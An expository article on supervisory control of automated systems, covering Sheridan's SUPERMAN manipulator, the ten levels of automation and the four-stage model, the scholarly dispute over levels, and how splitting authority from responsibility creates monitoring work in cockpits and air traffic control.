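# Authority boundaries and monitoring load in supervisory control of automated systems

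## What the human supervisor of an automated system does

In supervisory control, a person instructs, monitors and intermittently overrides a machine that closes its own control loop. A machine closes a control loop when it senses the result of its last action and corrects the next one, as a thermostat does with room temperature. Pilots work this way when the autopilot is on, and so do operators of power stations, chemical plants and factory robots. The machine makes the moment-to-moment corrections, so much of the person's remaining work is watching. The amount of watching depends largely on how authority is divided between them, including what the machine may do alone and when a person must step in.

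Brooks and Sheridan, in *Superman*, trace supervisory control to a 1967 proposal by Ferrell and Sheridan for deep space, where long signal delays make it hard to steer a mechanical arm by hand. Thomas Sheridan, a mechanical engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), later applied it undersea. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed what engineers then knew about teleoperators, the vehicles and arms that a person operates from a distance. An undersea vehicle without a cable has to communicate by sound, which travels through water at about 1,600 metres per second. Experimenters had already found that delays could make a manual task take four times as long or more.

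The remedy was to put a computer in the remote device. In the MIT group's definition, the device also has sensors and motors, and can decide and act alone for short periods and under restricted conditions. A person monitors it and occasionally operates it directly or reprograms it. The limits on time and conditions are important here because they make the machine's limited authority part of the definition.

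Sheridan and Hennessy (1984), in *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, also allow a looser sense of supervisory control, in which the computer merely translates a person's commands into detailed actions, or raw data into a summary, without checking the results for itself. They point out that the supervisor may not be able to tell whether the computer is doing its own checking, because everything the supervisor sees and does passes through the computer either way.

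### Removing a nut with SUPERMAN

Thurston Brooks, then a master's student at MIT, and Sheridan tried the idea out on a system called SUPERMAN. The operator held a master arm, and a second arm (the slave) copied its movements. A computer could also drive the slave arm in place of the operator. The operator programmed the system from a console with one button for each command.

The program for taking a nut off a bolt was fourteen lines long. The operator first declared the task "relative", so that all positions were measured from where the hand started and the same program worked for any nut at any angle. The operator then placed the hand on a nut and recorded the position, set a gripping force, turned the wrist through 180 degrees and recorded that position too. The next lines made the arm pull back a short way along the bolt and compared the resistance with a threshold of 100 units. If the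 resistance was above the threshold, the nut was still on the thread, and the program moved the hand back, opened the jaws and returned to the top for another half-turn. If the resistance was lower, the nut was free and the program ended.

From then on the operator only had to steer the hand to a nut and press a button. The computer recalculated all the positions from that starting point and repeated the half-turns for as long as the force test required. It decided only whether to continue, using one comparison after every turn. The operator still had to find the nut, because Brooks and Sheridan judged the image processing of the day too complicated, unreliable and expensive for the task.

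The operator could override the computer at once by pulling on the master arm. A STOP button froze the arm until the operator told it to continue, jump to another part of the program or return to manual control, and a red panic button cut the power. The computer also halted the work if the arm hit something. It backed the arm away, sounded a series of beeps and waited for instructions.

While a program ran, the master arm stayed frozen and the slave arm moved, so the two were in different positions when the operator pulled on the master to take over. Switching control directly would have made the slave jump, so SUPERMAN preserved the mismatch at first and then reduced it gradually. Brooks and Sheridan also ran a small simulated emergency in which two operators had to take control of the moving arm and steer it around an imaginary wall. They had the most trouble with abrupt changes of course.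 One operator's average distance from the ideal path peaked at 7.2 inches and the other's at 3.5, which Brooks and Sheridan attributed partly to reaction time. Two people are too few to establish much, but the trial shows that an operator can struggle for a few seconds after taking over even when the takeover control works as designed.

Whether the whole arrangement was better than manual control is a separate matter. Brooks and Sheridan, in *Experimental Evaluation of the Concept of Supervisory Manipulation*, compared it with four kinds of manual control on six tasks, in 680 runs. They report that it improved on every kind except a master arm that let the operator feel the forces on the slave, which was slightly faster but more prone to error. The detailed results are a little less favourable: for picking up samples and for digging, a master arm without any force feedback was faster too.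 For the nut, moreover, nobody timed the supervised version from start to finish. Brooks and Sheridan calculated it as

total time = time for the operator to guide the hand to the nut + time for the computer to run the program,

taking the first term from the manual runs and treating the second as constant. The sampling task also produced a mistake that manual control had no room for. Operators sometimes pressed the wrong button, and the arm duly delivered the sample to the wrong bucket.

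### The supervisor's functions

In *Automation*, Sheridan divides the supervisor's work into six functions: planning, programming, monitoring, diagnosing, intervening and learning. In the nut example, planning means deciding that the operator will locate the nut and the computer will unscrew it. Programming means entering the fourteen lines. The operator monitors by watching the arm on a television screen, and intervenes by pulling on the master arm or pressing STOP. The operator might also learn that the force threshold is too low for rusty bolts, and change it before the next dive.

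Diagnosing is easy to overlook, and Sheridan and Hennessy's earlier list of five functions omits it. It seems to deserve its own place, because an operator who sees that something has gone wrong still has to work out what it is to choose the right response. A computer can do part of this work. In Brooks's program for screwing in a bolt, the computer measured the twisting force during the first turn, and too much force meant a crossed thread. It then pulled gently on the bolt, and too little resistance meant that the thread had not caught.

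The supervisor's functions run at different speeds. Sheridan and Hennessy describe a fast inner loop of monitoring and small adjustments, a slower loop in which an intervention leads to new instructions, and an even slower loop in which experience changes the plans. They also argue that a supervisor cannot be aware of everything that happens in a complex, partly autonomous system, and might not be able to absorb it all even with access to every reading. If so, monitoring is always selective, and the supervisor needs some basis for choosing what to look at and what to leave to the machine.

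### Sharing and trading control

*Shared control versus traded control in driving* (De Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink, 2022) quotes a distinction from the 1978 report that engineers still use. A person and a computer share control when they work on the same task at the same time, and trade control when they work on it at different times. A car can combine the two. The driver and car share control of the steering when the wheel gently pushes back against a driver who drifts out of lane, while the driver trades control of speed to the car when adaptive cruise control keeps the distance to the car in front.

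The MIT group described two possible roles for the computer under each arrangement. In shared control, it can extend the person's performance beyond its normal limits, or relieve the person by making the work easier. In traded control, it can back the person up, by taking over if the person fails, or replace the person. Automatic emergency braking is a backup because it acts only when the driver has failed to brake in time.

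Later writers have defined these terms more narrowly. De Winter and colleagues follow a definition in which control is shared only if either party could do the task alone under the right conditions. This excludes the computers that stabilise certain military aircraft, because no pilot could fly those aircraft unaided, although the computers could fairly be described as "extending" the pilot. De Winter and colleagues also complain that people, including experts, use "shared control" for almost any imperfect automation that needs a human, when many of these systems involve trading control instead.

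The difference between shared and traded control affects what the operator needs to notice. Brooks and Sheridan recommend that an interface for shared control be "transparent", so that the operator can forget about it and attend to the task, and that an interface for traded control be "apparent", so that nobody can miss a change of control. For example, the master arm could jolt suddenly as the computer hands over control. They would add a light and a sound, reasoning that a signal sent through several senses is harder to overlook.

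### Authority and its boundary

Authority here means being assigned to carry out a task or make a decision. Responsibility means being held accountable for the outcome. When a machine does the work and a person answers for the result, there is an authority-responsibility mismatch. An authority boundary defines which actions a machine may take, under which conditions, and who takes over from it. SUPERMAN's computer could turn, pull and release, so long as the forces stayed within bounds, until the nut came off or the operator stepped in. In nuclear power stations, as Sheridan and Hennessy describe them, the boundary depends on how severe the fault is. Automatic systems insert the control rods and inject coolant in an extreme emergency, while the operators take the follow-up actions and manage lesser faults. Sheridan and Verplank's report also contains a ten-level scale of ways to divide decisions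 between person and computer.

A boundary may exist on paper and still be unclear to the person working with it, who may not know, for example, who or what is acting. A modern car may have lane-keeping assistance, emergency braking and traffic-light detection, and de Winter and colleagues note that drivers can have difficulty telling which of these is active. A driver who believes the car is steering when it is only regulating its speed leaves the steering unattended.

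In other cases the person knows that the machine is acting, but not what it is allowed to do. Suppose a household buys a heating controller that adjusts itself to the family's habits, and one evening the house is cold. The controller may have broken, or it may have lowered the heating to save energy, as its settings allow. If the family does not know the limits of the controller's authority, it cannot tell a fault from a permitted action and has to investigate both.

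The moment at which control changes hands can also be unclear. Sheridan and Hennessy give the lift as the simplest case of supervisory control. Someone sees a passenger coming and presses the "door open" button, which overrides the automatic closing. It is clear when this person takes control, but less clear when the lift takes it back, because the person who lets go of the button usually has no idea whether the door will close at once or in five seconds. Returning control to a robot raises a similar problem. Kortenkamp, Bonasso and colleagues point out that when a person has taken over part of a robot's task, the robot has no information about what the person moved or which steps the person finished. This can lead to errors when the robot resumes, some of them dangerous.

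### Measuring workload and situation awareness

Workload is the total demand of all tasks on a person. One part of it is monitoring load, the attention, time and effort it takes to watch a machine. White, in *A Qualitative Systems Dynamic Model of Human Monitoring of Automated systems*, collects evidence that automation, which engineers long expected to reduce workload, can also increase it. White gives the example of an automatic monitor for aircraft doors. When the warning comes on, the crew must decide whether they are in danger, the indicator has failed or the automatic system has failed.

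Ratings are the easiest measure to collect. The best-known instrument is the NASA Task Load Index, which Sandra Hart and Lowell Staveland published in 1988. After a task, a person rates six things from 0 to 100: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, their own performance (where a higher number means worse), effort and frustration. The person then goes through all fifteen possible pairs of these and picks, in each pair, the one that contributed more to the workload. The number of times a person picks an item is its weight *w*, and with *r* for the rating the score is

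workload = (*w*₁*r*₁ + *w*₂*r*₂ + … + *w*₆*r*₆) / 15.

Many researchers use an unweighted average. With or without weights, a single score can stay the same when the kind of work changes. If automation cuts physical demand from 60 to 10 and raises mental demand from 40 to 90, the unweighted average does not change.

Second-task methods measure workload through performance instead of opinion. The experimenter asks the person to put the main job first and use any spare capacity for an extra task, such as pressing a key at every tone. Slow or missed responses suggest that the main job leaves little capacity to spare. The extra task adds some load itself. A more serious problem in monitoring is that a person may answer every tone promptly either because watching the machine is easy or because they have stopped watching it. Experimenters therefore need to check whether the person also notices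 failures. Bodily signs such as heart rate and pupil size can be measured without an extra task, but they change with stress and lighting as well as workload.

Situation awareness means perceiving the relevant facts, understanding them and anticipating what follows. De Winter and colleagues illustrate it with a parked sports car whose front wheels are turned. An aware driver sees the wheels, realises that the car might pull out and gets ready to brake. In a simulator, researchers can measure situation awareness with the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique, in which they freeze the scene, hide the displays and ask what was happening and what would have come next. They cannot freeze real traffic, so in the Situation Present Assessment Method they ask questions while the task continues and count quick, correct answers as a sign of awareness. Eye-tracking requires no questions, but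 it records only where a person looked, so it cannot show whether a driver who looked at the turned wheels realised that the car might pull out.

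## Scales for dividing decisions between human and machine

In 1951 the psychologist Paul Fitts, writing about how to improve air traffic control, listed what "men are better at" and what "machines are better at". He credited people with detecting faint signals, improvising and exercising judgement, and machines with reacting quickly, applying great force smoothly and reasoning deductively. Sheridan, in *Automation as alien*, considers the list well out of date because sensors and computers have overtaken people on many of the items. The list also has only two columns, so each job belongs to either the person or the machine. Sheridan recalls in *Modeling Human–System Interaction* that he and Verplank proposed their levels of automation to counter the popular belief that a system was either automated or not.

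### The ten levels

In the 1978 report the scale took up three pages. It had one column for the person's functions, another for the computer's, and arrows showing which function led to which. Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2011), in *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*, point out that later writers usually reprint a condensed list, which covers only the computer's part. The supervisor's part mostly follows from it:

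| Level | What the computer does | What the supervisor must do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | Find the options, choose one and carry it out |
| 2 | Lists all the options | Choose from the list and act |
| 3 | Cuts the list to a few | Choose from the shortlist and act, bearing in mind that a better option may be missing |
| 4 | Suggests one option | Judge the suggestion, then follow it or find another |
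| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | Judge the suggestion and approve or refuse it |
| 6 | Carries out its choice unless the person vetoes it within a limited time | Notice the plan, judge it and, if it is wrong, stop it before the deadline |
| 7 | Acts, then always reports | Read the report and correct any mistake |
| 8 | Acts, and reports only on request | Decide when to ask |
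| 9 | Acts, and reports only if it decides to | Look for mistakes that it has not reported |
| 10 | Decides and acts without regard to the person | Nothing in the decision itself; the person can only watch the results |

Suppose an air traffic controller has a computer aid for keeping aircraft apart. Two airliners at the same altitude are 60 nautical miles apart and flying straight at each other at 450 knots each, so they will meet in four minutes. At level 1 the controller works out the possible turns and climbs alone. At level 2 the aid lists them, at level 3 it shows the best three, and at level 4 it suggests turning the eastbound aircraft 20 degrees to the right. At all four levels the controller still has to speak to the pilot, so the controller chooses every instruction that goes out.

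Sheridan and Verplank meant each level to describe one decision. The title of their table, which Johnson and colleagues quote, limits the scale to "a single elemental decisive step". A whole job can therefore involve several levels. With SUPERMAN, for example, the computer's decision to give the nut another half-turn belongs near the top of the scale, and the operator's choice of nut belongs at the bottom.

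### Approval, veto and report

Between levels 5 and 7, the controller goes from permitting actions to correcting them. At level 5, the aid sends the turn to the pilot only after the controller approves it. If the controller is busy with another aircraft, the turn isn't sent and the two airliners keep getting closer. At level 6, the aid sends the turn unless the controller vetoes it, even if the controller is too busy to check it. A lapse of attention can therefore delay a good action at level 5 or allow a bad one at level 6. Which is worse depends on the task. Waiting is dangerous when two aircraft are about to collide, but if the aid's job were to delete old flight records, acting without an answer would be the greater danger.

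Level 6 also imposes a deadline. If the aid shows its plan on a screen for 30 seconds, and the controller needs 10 seconds to judge it and respond, then

longest safe look away from the screen = 30 − 10 = 20 seconds.

With an audible alert, the controller would not need to keep checking the screen, but would still need 10 seconds to judge each plan. If four plans appeared at once, the controller would have time to judge only three.

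The time a person has to veto the computer at level 6 depends on the version of the scale. In the original wording the computer informs the person "in plenty of time to stop it", whereas the condensed list gives the person "a restricted time to veto". A person working at level 6 may therefore be able to finish another job first or may have to drop it. Johnson and colleagues also noticed that the original table has no function for stopping the computer at this level, although the person needs one and has to watch while the computer works. They suspect that the omission comes from listing the steps one after another, when the person and the computer are busy at the same time.

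At level 7 the aid turns the aircraft and then reports it. The controller cannot prevent a bad turn, only correct it, and the time available depends on how soon the turn would bring the aircraft close to another one. When actions are easy to undo, level 7 can take less attention than level 6, because the controller can read several reports together at a convenient moment. The report comes too late if the action cannot be undone. Level 5 seems safer for irreversible actions because the controller must approve each one, but a controller who has to approve hundreds may scrutinise each one less.

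Above level 7, the aid reports less of what it does. At level 8 it reports only when asked, so the controller has to think of asking. At level 9, no report may mean that the aid did nothing, or that it did something it did not classify as worth reporting. A controller who is still responsible for the outcome then has to search the radar screen for changes that a level 7 aid would have reported. Monitoring load can therefore rise with the level, even though the aid is doing more of the work.

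### Four stages, each with its own level

Before anyone can turn an aircraft out of danger, a person or a machine has to find out where the aircraft are and work out that they are going to meet. The ten levels say little about this. Sheridan later worked with two psychologists, Raja Parasuraman and Christopher Wickens, on a model that includes it. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, distinguish four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and acting. A machine can do any amount of the work at each stage, from none to all. The wording of the ten levels fits the deciding stage best, and for the others it is easier to speak of low and high. The controller's aid might have this profile:

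| Stage | What the aid does | Level | What the controller must watch for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | Collects the position, height and speed of every aircraft | High | Aircraft that are missing from the screen or in the wrong place |
| Analysing it | Projects the paths forward and warns if two aircraft will come too close | High | False warnings, and conflicts without a warning |
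| Deciding | Suggests one turn | 4 | Suggestions that would cause a new conflict |
| Acting | Nothing, because the controller speaks to the pilot | Low | Pilots who mishear or do not comply |

In its simplest form the analysis is a projection along straight lines. The two airliners approach each other at 15 nautical miles a minute, so after *t* minutes the gap between them is

gap = 60 − 15*t*.

If the rules require at least five miles between aircraft, the aid calculates that the gap will be too small after three minutes and 40 seconds, and gives a warning. Because the aid projects each path as a straight line, the warning is false if one of the pilots is about to make a planned turn away, and there is no warning if a pilot is about to turn into the path of a third aircraft. A controller who knows the planned routes can catch both errors, but only by continuing to look for conflicts, which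 is the job the aid was supposed to take over.

The profile shows this dependence. A reader told only that the aid worked at level 4 would know that the controller receives suggestions and can reject them, but not that the controller relies on the aid to find the conflicts. If the aid misses a conflict, there may be nothing on the screen to prompt a check.

Parasuraman and colleagues intended the model as a design procedure as well as a description. The designer first sorts the functions a machine could take over into the four stages and picks a provisional level for each. The designer then evaluates each level against the primary criteria, which are its effects on the person's performance, including mental workload, situation awareness, complacency and the loss of skills through lack of practice. The secondary criteria include the reliability of the automation and the consequences of a wrong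 decision or action. If a level does badly on either set, the designer changes it and evaluates it again.

For example, the designer of the controller's aid might consider raising the deciding stage from level 4 to level 7 and automating the instructions to pilots. The controller's workload would probably fall, because the controller would no longer have to talk to pilots to resolve a conflict. But the controller might not know why an aircraft had turned, might stop checking the aid's choices, and would get less practice at resolving conflicts. The change also does poorly on the secondary criteria, because even a rare mistake could put two aircraft on a collision course if nobody checked it. The designer might therefore leave the decision at level 4 and improve the warnings instead, since a wrong warning would only waste some of the controller's time.

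Parasuraman and colleagues present the model as an objective basis for deciding what to automate and how far, but its criteria have no common unit. If a design saves the controller ten minutes of work an hour but makes a missed conflict harder to notice, the procedure does not specify how to weigh one against the other. Sheridan himself came to doubt that a science of dividing work between people and machines was possible. In a comment quoted in EE World's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles*, he expects the design of large systems to remain mostly a matter of "experience, art, and iterative trial and error".

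### What a level leaves open

Even a full profile does not establish who is responsible for a mistake. EE World reports that David Kaber, an industrial engineer who has developed such scales, includes this in a list of conceptual criticisms. The question can matter a great deal after an accident. *Unsafe At Any Level*, in Communications of the ACM, recounts the death of a driver whose Tesla hit a highway barrier in California in 2018. Tesla denied responsibility, arguing that the driver knew Autopilot was imperfect and could not have been paying attention to the road.

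Accountability also affects how much a person has reason to monitor an automated system. A controller accountable for every turn that a level 7 aid makes should probably check each report as it arrives. If someone else were accountable, the controller could leave the reports until the end of the shift, even though the aid would still be at level 7.

A level on such a scale does not show where the machine's competence ends. Johnson and colleagues cite the Urban Challenge, a driverless car competition run by the US defence research agency DARPA. Some of the cars could follow a road but not deal with traffic. One could call them semi-autonomous, because they could not complete the course, or fully autonomous at driving on an empty road. Johnson and colleagues conclude that autonomy is a relationship between a machine and a task in a given situation, and that almost any machine is fully autonomous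 if the task is small enough.

Supervisors often need to watch for conditions that the automation isn't designed to handle. Aerospace engineers Karen Feigh and Amy Pritchett reviewed the ways of dividing work between people and machines in *Requirements for effective function allocation* (2014). They note that many automatic flight systems are not approved for unusual attitudes, such as a steep bank, or for conditions in which ice may have built up on vital sensors. The crew therefore has to monitor for ice as well as monitor the autopilot. If another autopilot had the same profile across all four stages but could cope with ice, its crew would have less to monitor.

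The demands on the supervisor can change even when the level of automation stays the same. Feigh and Pritchett describe how an order from air traffic control to change route can suddenly create a lot of work in a highly automated cockpit. The crew has to reprogram the flight system while answering the controller and perhaps finding new charts. The workload would still look low if it were averaged over the whole flight.

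Functions that look separate can also interfere with each other. In Feigh and Pritchett's example, a pilot controls the aircraft's pitch (how far the nose points up or down) while an autothrottle controls the engines. When the autothrottle changes the speed, the pitch changes as well, and the pilot has to correct it. A designer who looked only at each function's level of automation, manual for pitch and automatic for throttle, would miss this extra work.

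### The dispute over levels

Johnson and colleagues think levels are the wrong basis for designing how people and machines work together, and that filling the gaps would not be enough. They object that the scale mixes work on the task, such as finding options, selecting an action and starting it, with ways of coordinating that work, such as requesting, approving and reporting. They also doubt that a higher number means more power for the machine. A level 3 aid only draws up a shortlist, but if the controller has no other way to learn the options, the aid can determine the outcome by what it leaves off.

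Sheridan replies in *Modeling Human–System Interaction* that he and Verplank never intended the levels as guidance for designing systems. He had already remarked in 2000 that people took them "more seriously" than expected. This is a fair defence of the 1978 scale, which concerned single decisions, but it works less well for the four-stage model, which Sheridan helped to write and which does offer guidance to designers. Johnson and colleagues argue that the levels approach encourages the belief that a machine can replace a person in a task without changing anything else. But Parasuraman and colleagues also reject that belief, and they cite the ways automation changes human work as a reason to choose levels carefully.

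As an alternative, Johnson and colleagues propose "coactive design", in which the designer starts from what the person and the machine need from each other. At the point of approval, for example, the person needs to know the proposed action, the reasoning behind it and how confident the computer is. Knowing these needs helps someone designing a screen more than being told to build a level 5 system. The method is also relevant to monitoring, because a controller who can see the reasons for a turn does not have to work them out. But Johnson and colleagues illustrate the method with a hypothetical case, and do not test whether operators do better with it.

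Kaber (2019), in *Some recent advances in human-automation interaction design methods*, would use both levels of automation and coactive design. Engineers would use levels at the concept stage, when they are looking for feasible ways to divide the work, and add coactive design once they know what each party can do and have prototypes to study. That seems sensible, although it gives levels a much smaller role than many designers have given them.

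Feigh and Pritchett object instead that levels describe what the machine can do and leave the person's work in the background. If an engineer automates everything the technology permits, the tasks left to the person may not form a coherent job. A person's real influence also doesn't always match the level. A controller who is too busy to judge a low-level aid's suggestions may follow all of them, so the aid in effect makes the decisions. Conversely, a pilot may keep overriding a highly automated system.

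Feigh and Pritchett recommend that designers check any division of work against five requirements. First, each party must be able to do every function it receives. Second, it must be able to do all of them together under realistic conditions. The coordination between the parties must also be manageable, the division must suit the pace and interruptions of the work, and it should be chosen deliberately, before the technology and the screens exist. A scale for single decisions is most likely to miss the second requirement. A controller may be able to veto one turn in 30 seconds but unable to handle several vetoes, a radio call and a handover at once.

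Kaber responds to this kind of criticism by proposing that the description of each level include its likely effects on the person's performance, workload and situation awareness, both in normal conditions and when something goes wrong. As an example, he rewrote the standard levels of driving automation. According to EE World, he argues that level 3 on that scale, "conditional automation", should involve the driver more in navigating, monitoring the surroundings and the system, and intervening.

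Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning, who study operators in realistic simulators of nuclear plants and other complex processes, doubt that more detail will help. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, they report that Kaber defends levels as "handy" and as the best tool available until somebody finds a replacement. They answer that a model that predicts badly is not handy, and they see little support for the levels model's predictions in experiments on complex professional work. They also regard the lack of a replacement as a poor reason to keep a faulty concept. They warn that researchers who keep adding distinctions to fit each case will end up with descriptions of individual systems and no general predictions for a designer to use.

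The more a level specifies about the driver, the road and the possible failures, the fewer cars it fits, which is a serious difficulty for Kaber. Levels can still be useful as descriptions. A controller who knows that an aid is at "Level 6" knows that it will act if nobody answers, even if nobody can predict from the level how well the controller will perform.

The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman (2020) argues in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* that a single scale misleads designers into thinking that more automation must mean less human control. He puts the two on separate axes. A bicycle has low automation and high human control, a mousetrap is low on both, and an airbag has high automation but low human control because nobody has time to intervene in a crash. Shneiderman wants designers to aim more often for high levels of both, as in a surgical robot that lets a surgeon make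 more precise incisions.

Shneiderman knows about the four-stage model but thinks it still implies that full automation is the goal. That seems unfair to the model's history, since Sheridan and Verplank expected better computers to increase the need for good interaction between person and machine. A designer who follows the 2000 procedure may well choose a low level of automation at some stages. The surgical robot also fits the four stages quite easily, because the surgeon makes the decisions and the machine does much of the work of carrying them out. Shneiderman's criticism is stronger against people who give a whole system one number. For a single decision, the trade-off he rejects is often real. If the aid turns an aircraft without asking, the controller has less control over that turn than if the aid had waited for approval.

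In *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, Wickens (2017) also defends the combination of stages and levels, arguing that simplifying the model in some respects and elaborating it in others can answer some of Kaber's concerns about its use in design. His version rests on the degree of automation, which rises when a machine takes over later stages or more of each stage, and on a trade-off between the benefits when the machine works and the problems when it fails. According to a presentation published by NASA, designers can reduce those problems through transparency, which helps people keep track of the situation. If so, two systems with the same degree of automation can differ greatly in how easy they are to supervise, which is close to the critics' argument.

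Engineers and operators who have tried to work with levels have not always kept them. Jamieson and Skraaning describe a 2014 workshop on automated drilling at which a software architect from the oil services company Schlumberger asked whether anyone found the concept useful, and nobody said yes. They also cite a report for the US Federal Aviation Administration about airlines that had told pilots to use strictly defined levels of automation. Pilots can switch on the autopilot, the autothrottle and other features independently, and several airlines concluded that the resulting combinations did not fall into a single order. They changed their policies to let pilots choose whichever combination suited the situation. A pilot with only the autopilot on still has to manage the speed, while a pilot with only the autothrottle on has to fly the path by hand, and ranking one combination above the other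 would not help either pilot decide what to watch.

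## How separating authority from responsibility creates monitoring work

A pilot is responsible for the flight whichever automated features are on. If the autothrottle is holding the speed and the aircraft gets too slow, investigators will still ask why the crew let it happen. When one party has authority over a task and another is responsible for the result, the responsible party must check how the task is going, watch for trouble and perhaps step in. This authority-responsibility mismatch can also arise between two people. Designers who consider only which tasks each party performs can easily overlook the extra work it creates.

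### Woods's double bind

David Woods, then a researcher at Westinghouse, described an early version of the problem in *Cognitive Technologies* in 1985. He imagined a computer consultant that collects data from the user and recommends a solution. The user can request a justification before accepting or overriding the recommendation, and is responsible for the outcome.

Woods doubted that the user's authority to override the machine meant much in practice, because a user who can only accept or reject is likely to fall into one of two habits. Some users will reject everything, perhaps by looking for reasons to call the machine unreliable. Others will stop deciding and accept everything, because the consequences of a mistaken override would be too serious for them. If a doctor overrules the computer and the patient dies, the doctor will have to justify the decision, whereas a doctor who followed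 the computer can point to its advice. Woods called this a "responsibility/authority double-bind", and cited earlier reports of it among users of simpler decision aids and operators of automated plants.

People mostly avoid the problem when they consult each other. As Woods pointed out, someone who refers a case to a human specialist usually hands over both the authority and the responsibility for it.

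To escape the double bind without handing over the case, the user has to tell good recommendations from bad ones. Woods noted that researchers knew very little about how well people do this or how much expertise it takes. One method is to solve the problem independently and compare the answers, but this saves the user no work. Checking can even be harder than starting from scratch. Woods quotes an account of engineers who used a program to lay out integrated circuits. When the program left five wires unconnected, an engineer had to finish the job without knowing why it had put everything else where it did, and so had to rethink the whole layout.

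Woods's remedy was to have the machine supply evidence and leave the decision to the person responsible for it. This works better for a doctor who has an hour to make a diagnosis than for a pilot whose autopilot corrects the controls many times a second.

Nearly thirty years later, Feigh and Pritchett broadened the question from whether a person could really overrule the machine, which was Woods's main concern, to who has the authority and who has the responsibility for each function. In their view, a person remains accountable for what the automation does unless somebody has proved it safe in all foreseeable conditions. They also think designers judge machines by a lower standard than people. A manager considers whether a colleague can answer for a job before assigning it, but designers tend to consider only whether a machine can do the job in the conditions they expect. A supervisor who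 cannot tell whether the machine is right then has to trust it, and if that trust is misplaced, investigators blame human error.

### Taskwork and teamwork

Feigh and Pritchett distinguish taskwork, which the job requires however people and machines divide it, from teamwork, which is the work created by dividing it in a particular way. Controlling an airliner's speed during a descent is taskwork, because someone or something must do it. If the autopilot does it, the pilot has to set the autopilot's target speed, which is teamwork.

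A NASA-funded project at the Georgia Institute of Technology, led by the aerospace engineer Eric Johnson (not the Johnson of coactive design), turned this distinction into a computer model. In *Methodology to Support Dynamic Function Allocation Policies Between Humans and Flight Deck Automation*, Johnson illustrates the distinction with a pilot who controls the speed directly and adjusts it every two seconds. With the autopilot on, the pilot enters a new target speed about once a minute, or when air traffic control asks for one, and each entry takes two seconds. The target speed exists only because the pilot and the autopilot have to coordinate.

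The pilot would have to enter the target speed even if the autopilot's manufacturer were responsible for the aircraft's speed. But the pilot has to check that the aircraft reaches the target mainly because the pilot is responsible for the result. A designer can therefore predict teamwork such as entering targets from the division of authority alone, but needs to know the division of responsibility to predict teamwork such as checking results.

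Automating a task can also replace it with a new one. In today's cockpits the pilot usually hears the controller's instructions by radio and enters them into the flight computer. The project modelled a future cockpit in which the instructions go straight to the computer. The pilot no longer has to receive them but must confirm that the computer has received the right ones.

### Three aircraft and one controller

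It is hard to tell from a list of tasks how much monitoring a mismatch will produce, or when. Ijtsma, Pritchett and Bhattacharyya (2015), in *Computational Simulation of Authority-Responsibility Mismatches in Air-Ground Function Allocation*, estimated this by simulating three aircraft arriving at Amsterdam's Schiphol airport. One comes from the west and two from the east, 60 seconds apart, and all three merge into one stream for the same runway. The researchers could also have the aircraft from the west ask to land first, perhaps because it is carrying a patient, so that the others have to fall in behind it.

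The simulation has four agents: three flight crews and one air traffic controller. The software describes the work separately from the agents, so the researchers could give the same action to a crew or to the controller without changing the action. They grouped the actions into eight functions and tried five ways of dividing them. Each division gives the aircraft everything it had in the previous one, and more:

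| Functions given to the aircraft | What the aircraft gains |
|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing, because the controller has all eight |
| 3 | Vertical profile control, lateral control, and aircraft configuration (such as flaps and landing gear) |
| 4 | Speed control |
| 5 | Lateral profile management |
| 8 | Vertical profile management, speed management and the handling of unusual situations |

Ijtsma and colleagues used these five divisions for authority and the same five for responsibility, and simulated every pairing, which makes 25. Since each division contains the one before it, the number of mismatched functions is the difference between two figures:

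mismatched functions = |functions the aircraft carries out − functions the aircraft answers for|.

If the aircraft carries out more functions than it answers for, the controller has to monitor the crews. If it answers for more than it carries out, the crews have to monitor the controller. The 25 pairings work out as follows:

| Aircraft carries out | Answers for 0 | Answers for 3 | Answers for 4 | Answers for 5 | Answers for 8 |
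|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 3, crews monitor | 4, crews monitor | 5, crews monitor | 8, crews monitor |
| 3 | 3, controller monitors | None | 1, crews monitor | 2, crews monitor | 5, crews monitor |
| 4 | 4, controller monitors | 1, controller monitors | None | 1, crews monitor | 4, crews monitor |
| 5 | 5, controller monitors | 2, controller monitors | 1, controller monitors | None | 3, crews monitor |
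| 8 | 8, controller monitors | 5, controller monitors | 4, controller monitors | 3, controller monitors | None |

Suppose the crews carry out three of eight functions and are responsible for the same three. The controller carries out and is responsible for the other five, and so has nothing to monitor. To relieve the controller, the airport then lets the crews carry out all eight functions but leaves the responsibility where it was. The number of mismatches is now 8 − 3 = 5. The controller carries out nothing but has to monitor the five functions that the crews took over. The number of mismatches falls to zero only if the crews also take over responsibility for those five.

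Ijtsma and colleagues counted the actions in each run and found that giving the crews more authority increased the crews' tasks and reduced the controller's. Once they added monitoring, however, the total demand on each agent depended more on who was responsible than on who had authority.

The table explains only part of this result. A controller who is responsible for a function must either perform it or monitor it, so handing over authority alone does not reduce the controller's work. Handing responsibility to the crews while still performing the function does not reduce it either. If every function counted equally, authority and responsibility would matter equally. Responsibility's greater influence must therefore come from the actions themselves, but the paper does not explain how.

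The number of functions is a poor guide to the number of actions. An aircraft may need many speed adjustments during its descent, while an unusual situation may never arise. The monitoring work can also bunch together. In one run that Ijtsma and colleagues trace second by second, the crews carried out four functions and were responsible for three, so speed control was the only mismatch. (A caption reverses these figures, but then the crews, not the controller, would have had to do the monitoring.) The controller still had three bursts of heavy monitoring, starting 100, 180 and 480 seconds into the run. The controller's tasks peaked between 350 and 480 seconds, so the third burst began as that peak ended.

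Agents still need to communicate when every mismatch is removed. The simulation also recorded each time one agent needed information that another had set. Some of these exchanges came from monitoring, and they rose and fell with the mismatches. Others came from the tasks themselves and were most frequent when the crews and the controller had about equal shares of the work. An agent that does everything needs very little information from others. But if the aircraft carries out four functions and is responsible for the same four, the two sides still have to exchange a lot of information, even though neither has to monitor the other.

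The simulation is built on the assumption that mismatches lead to monitoring. Whenever the software detects a mismatch, it creates a monitoring action, which the responsible agent performs immediately every time the other agent acts. A real controller would check only occasionally, at intervals that depend on how quickly something could go wrong. The monitoring actions are also placeholders that do not specify what the controller looks at or how long it takes. The simulated agents are never late and never make mistakes.

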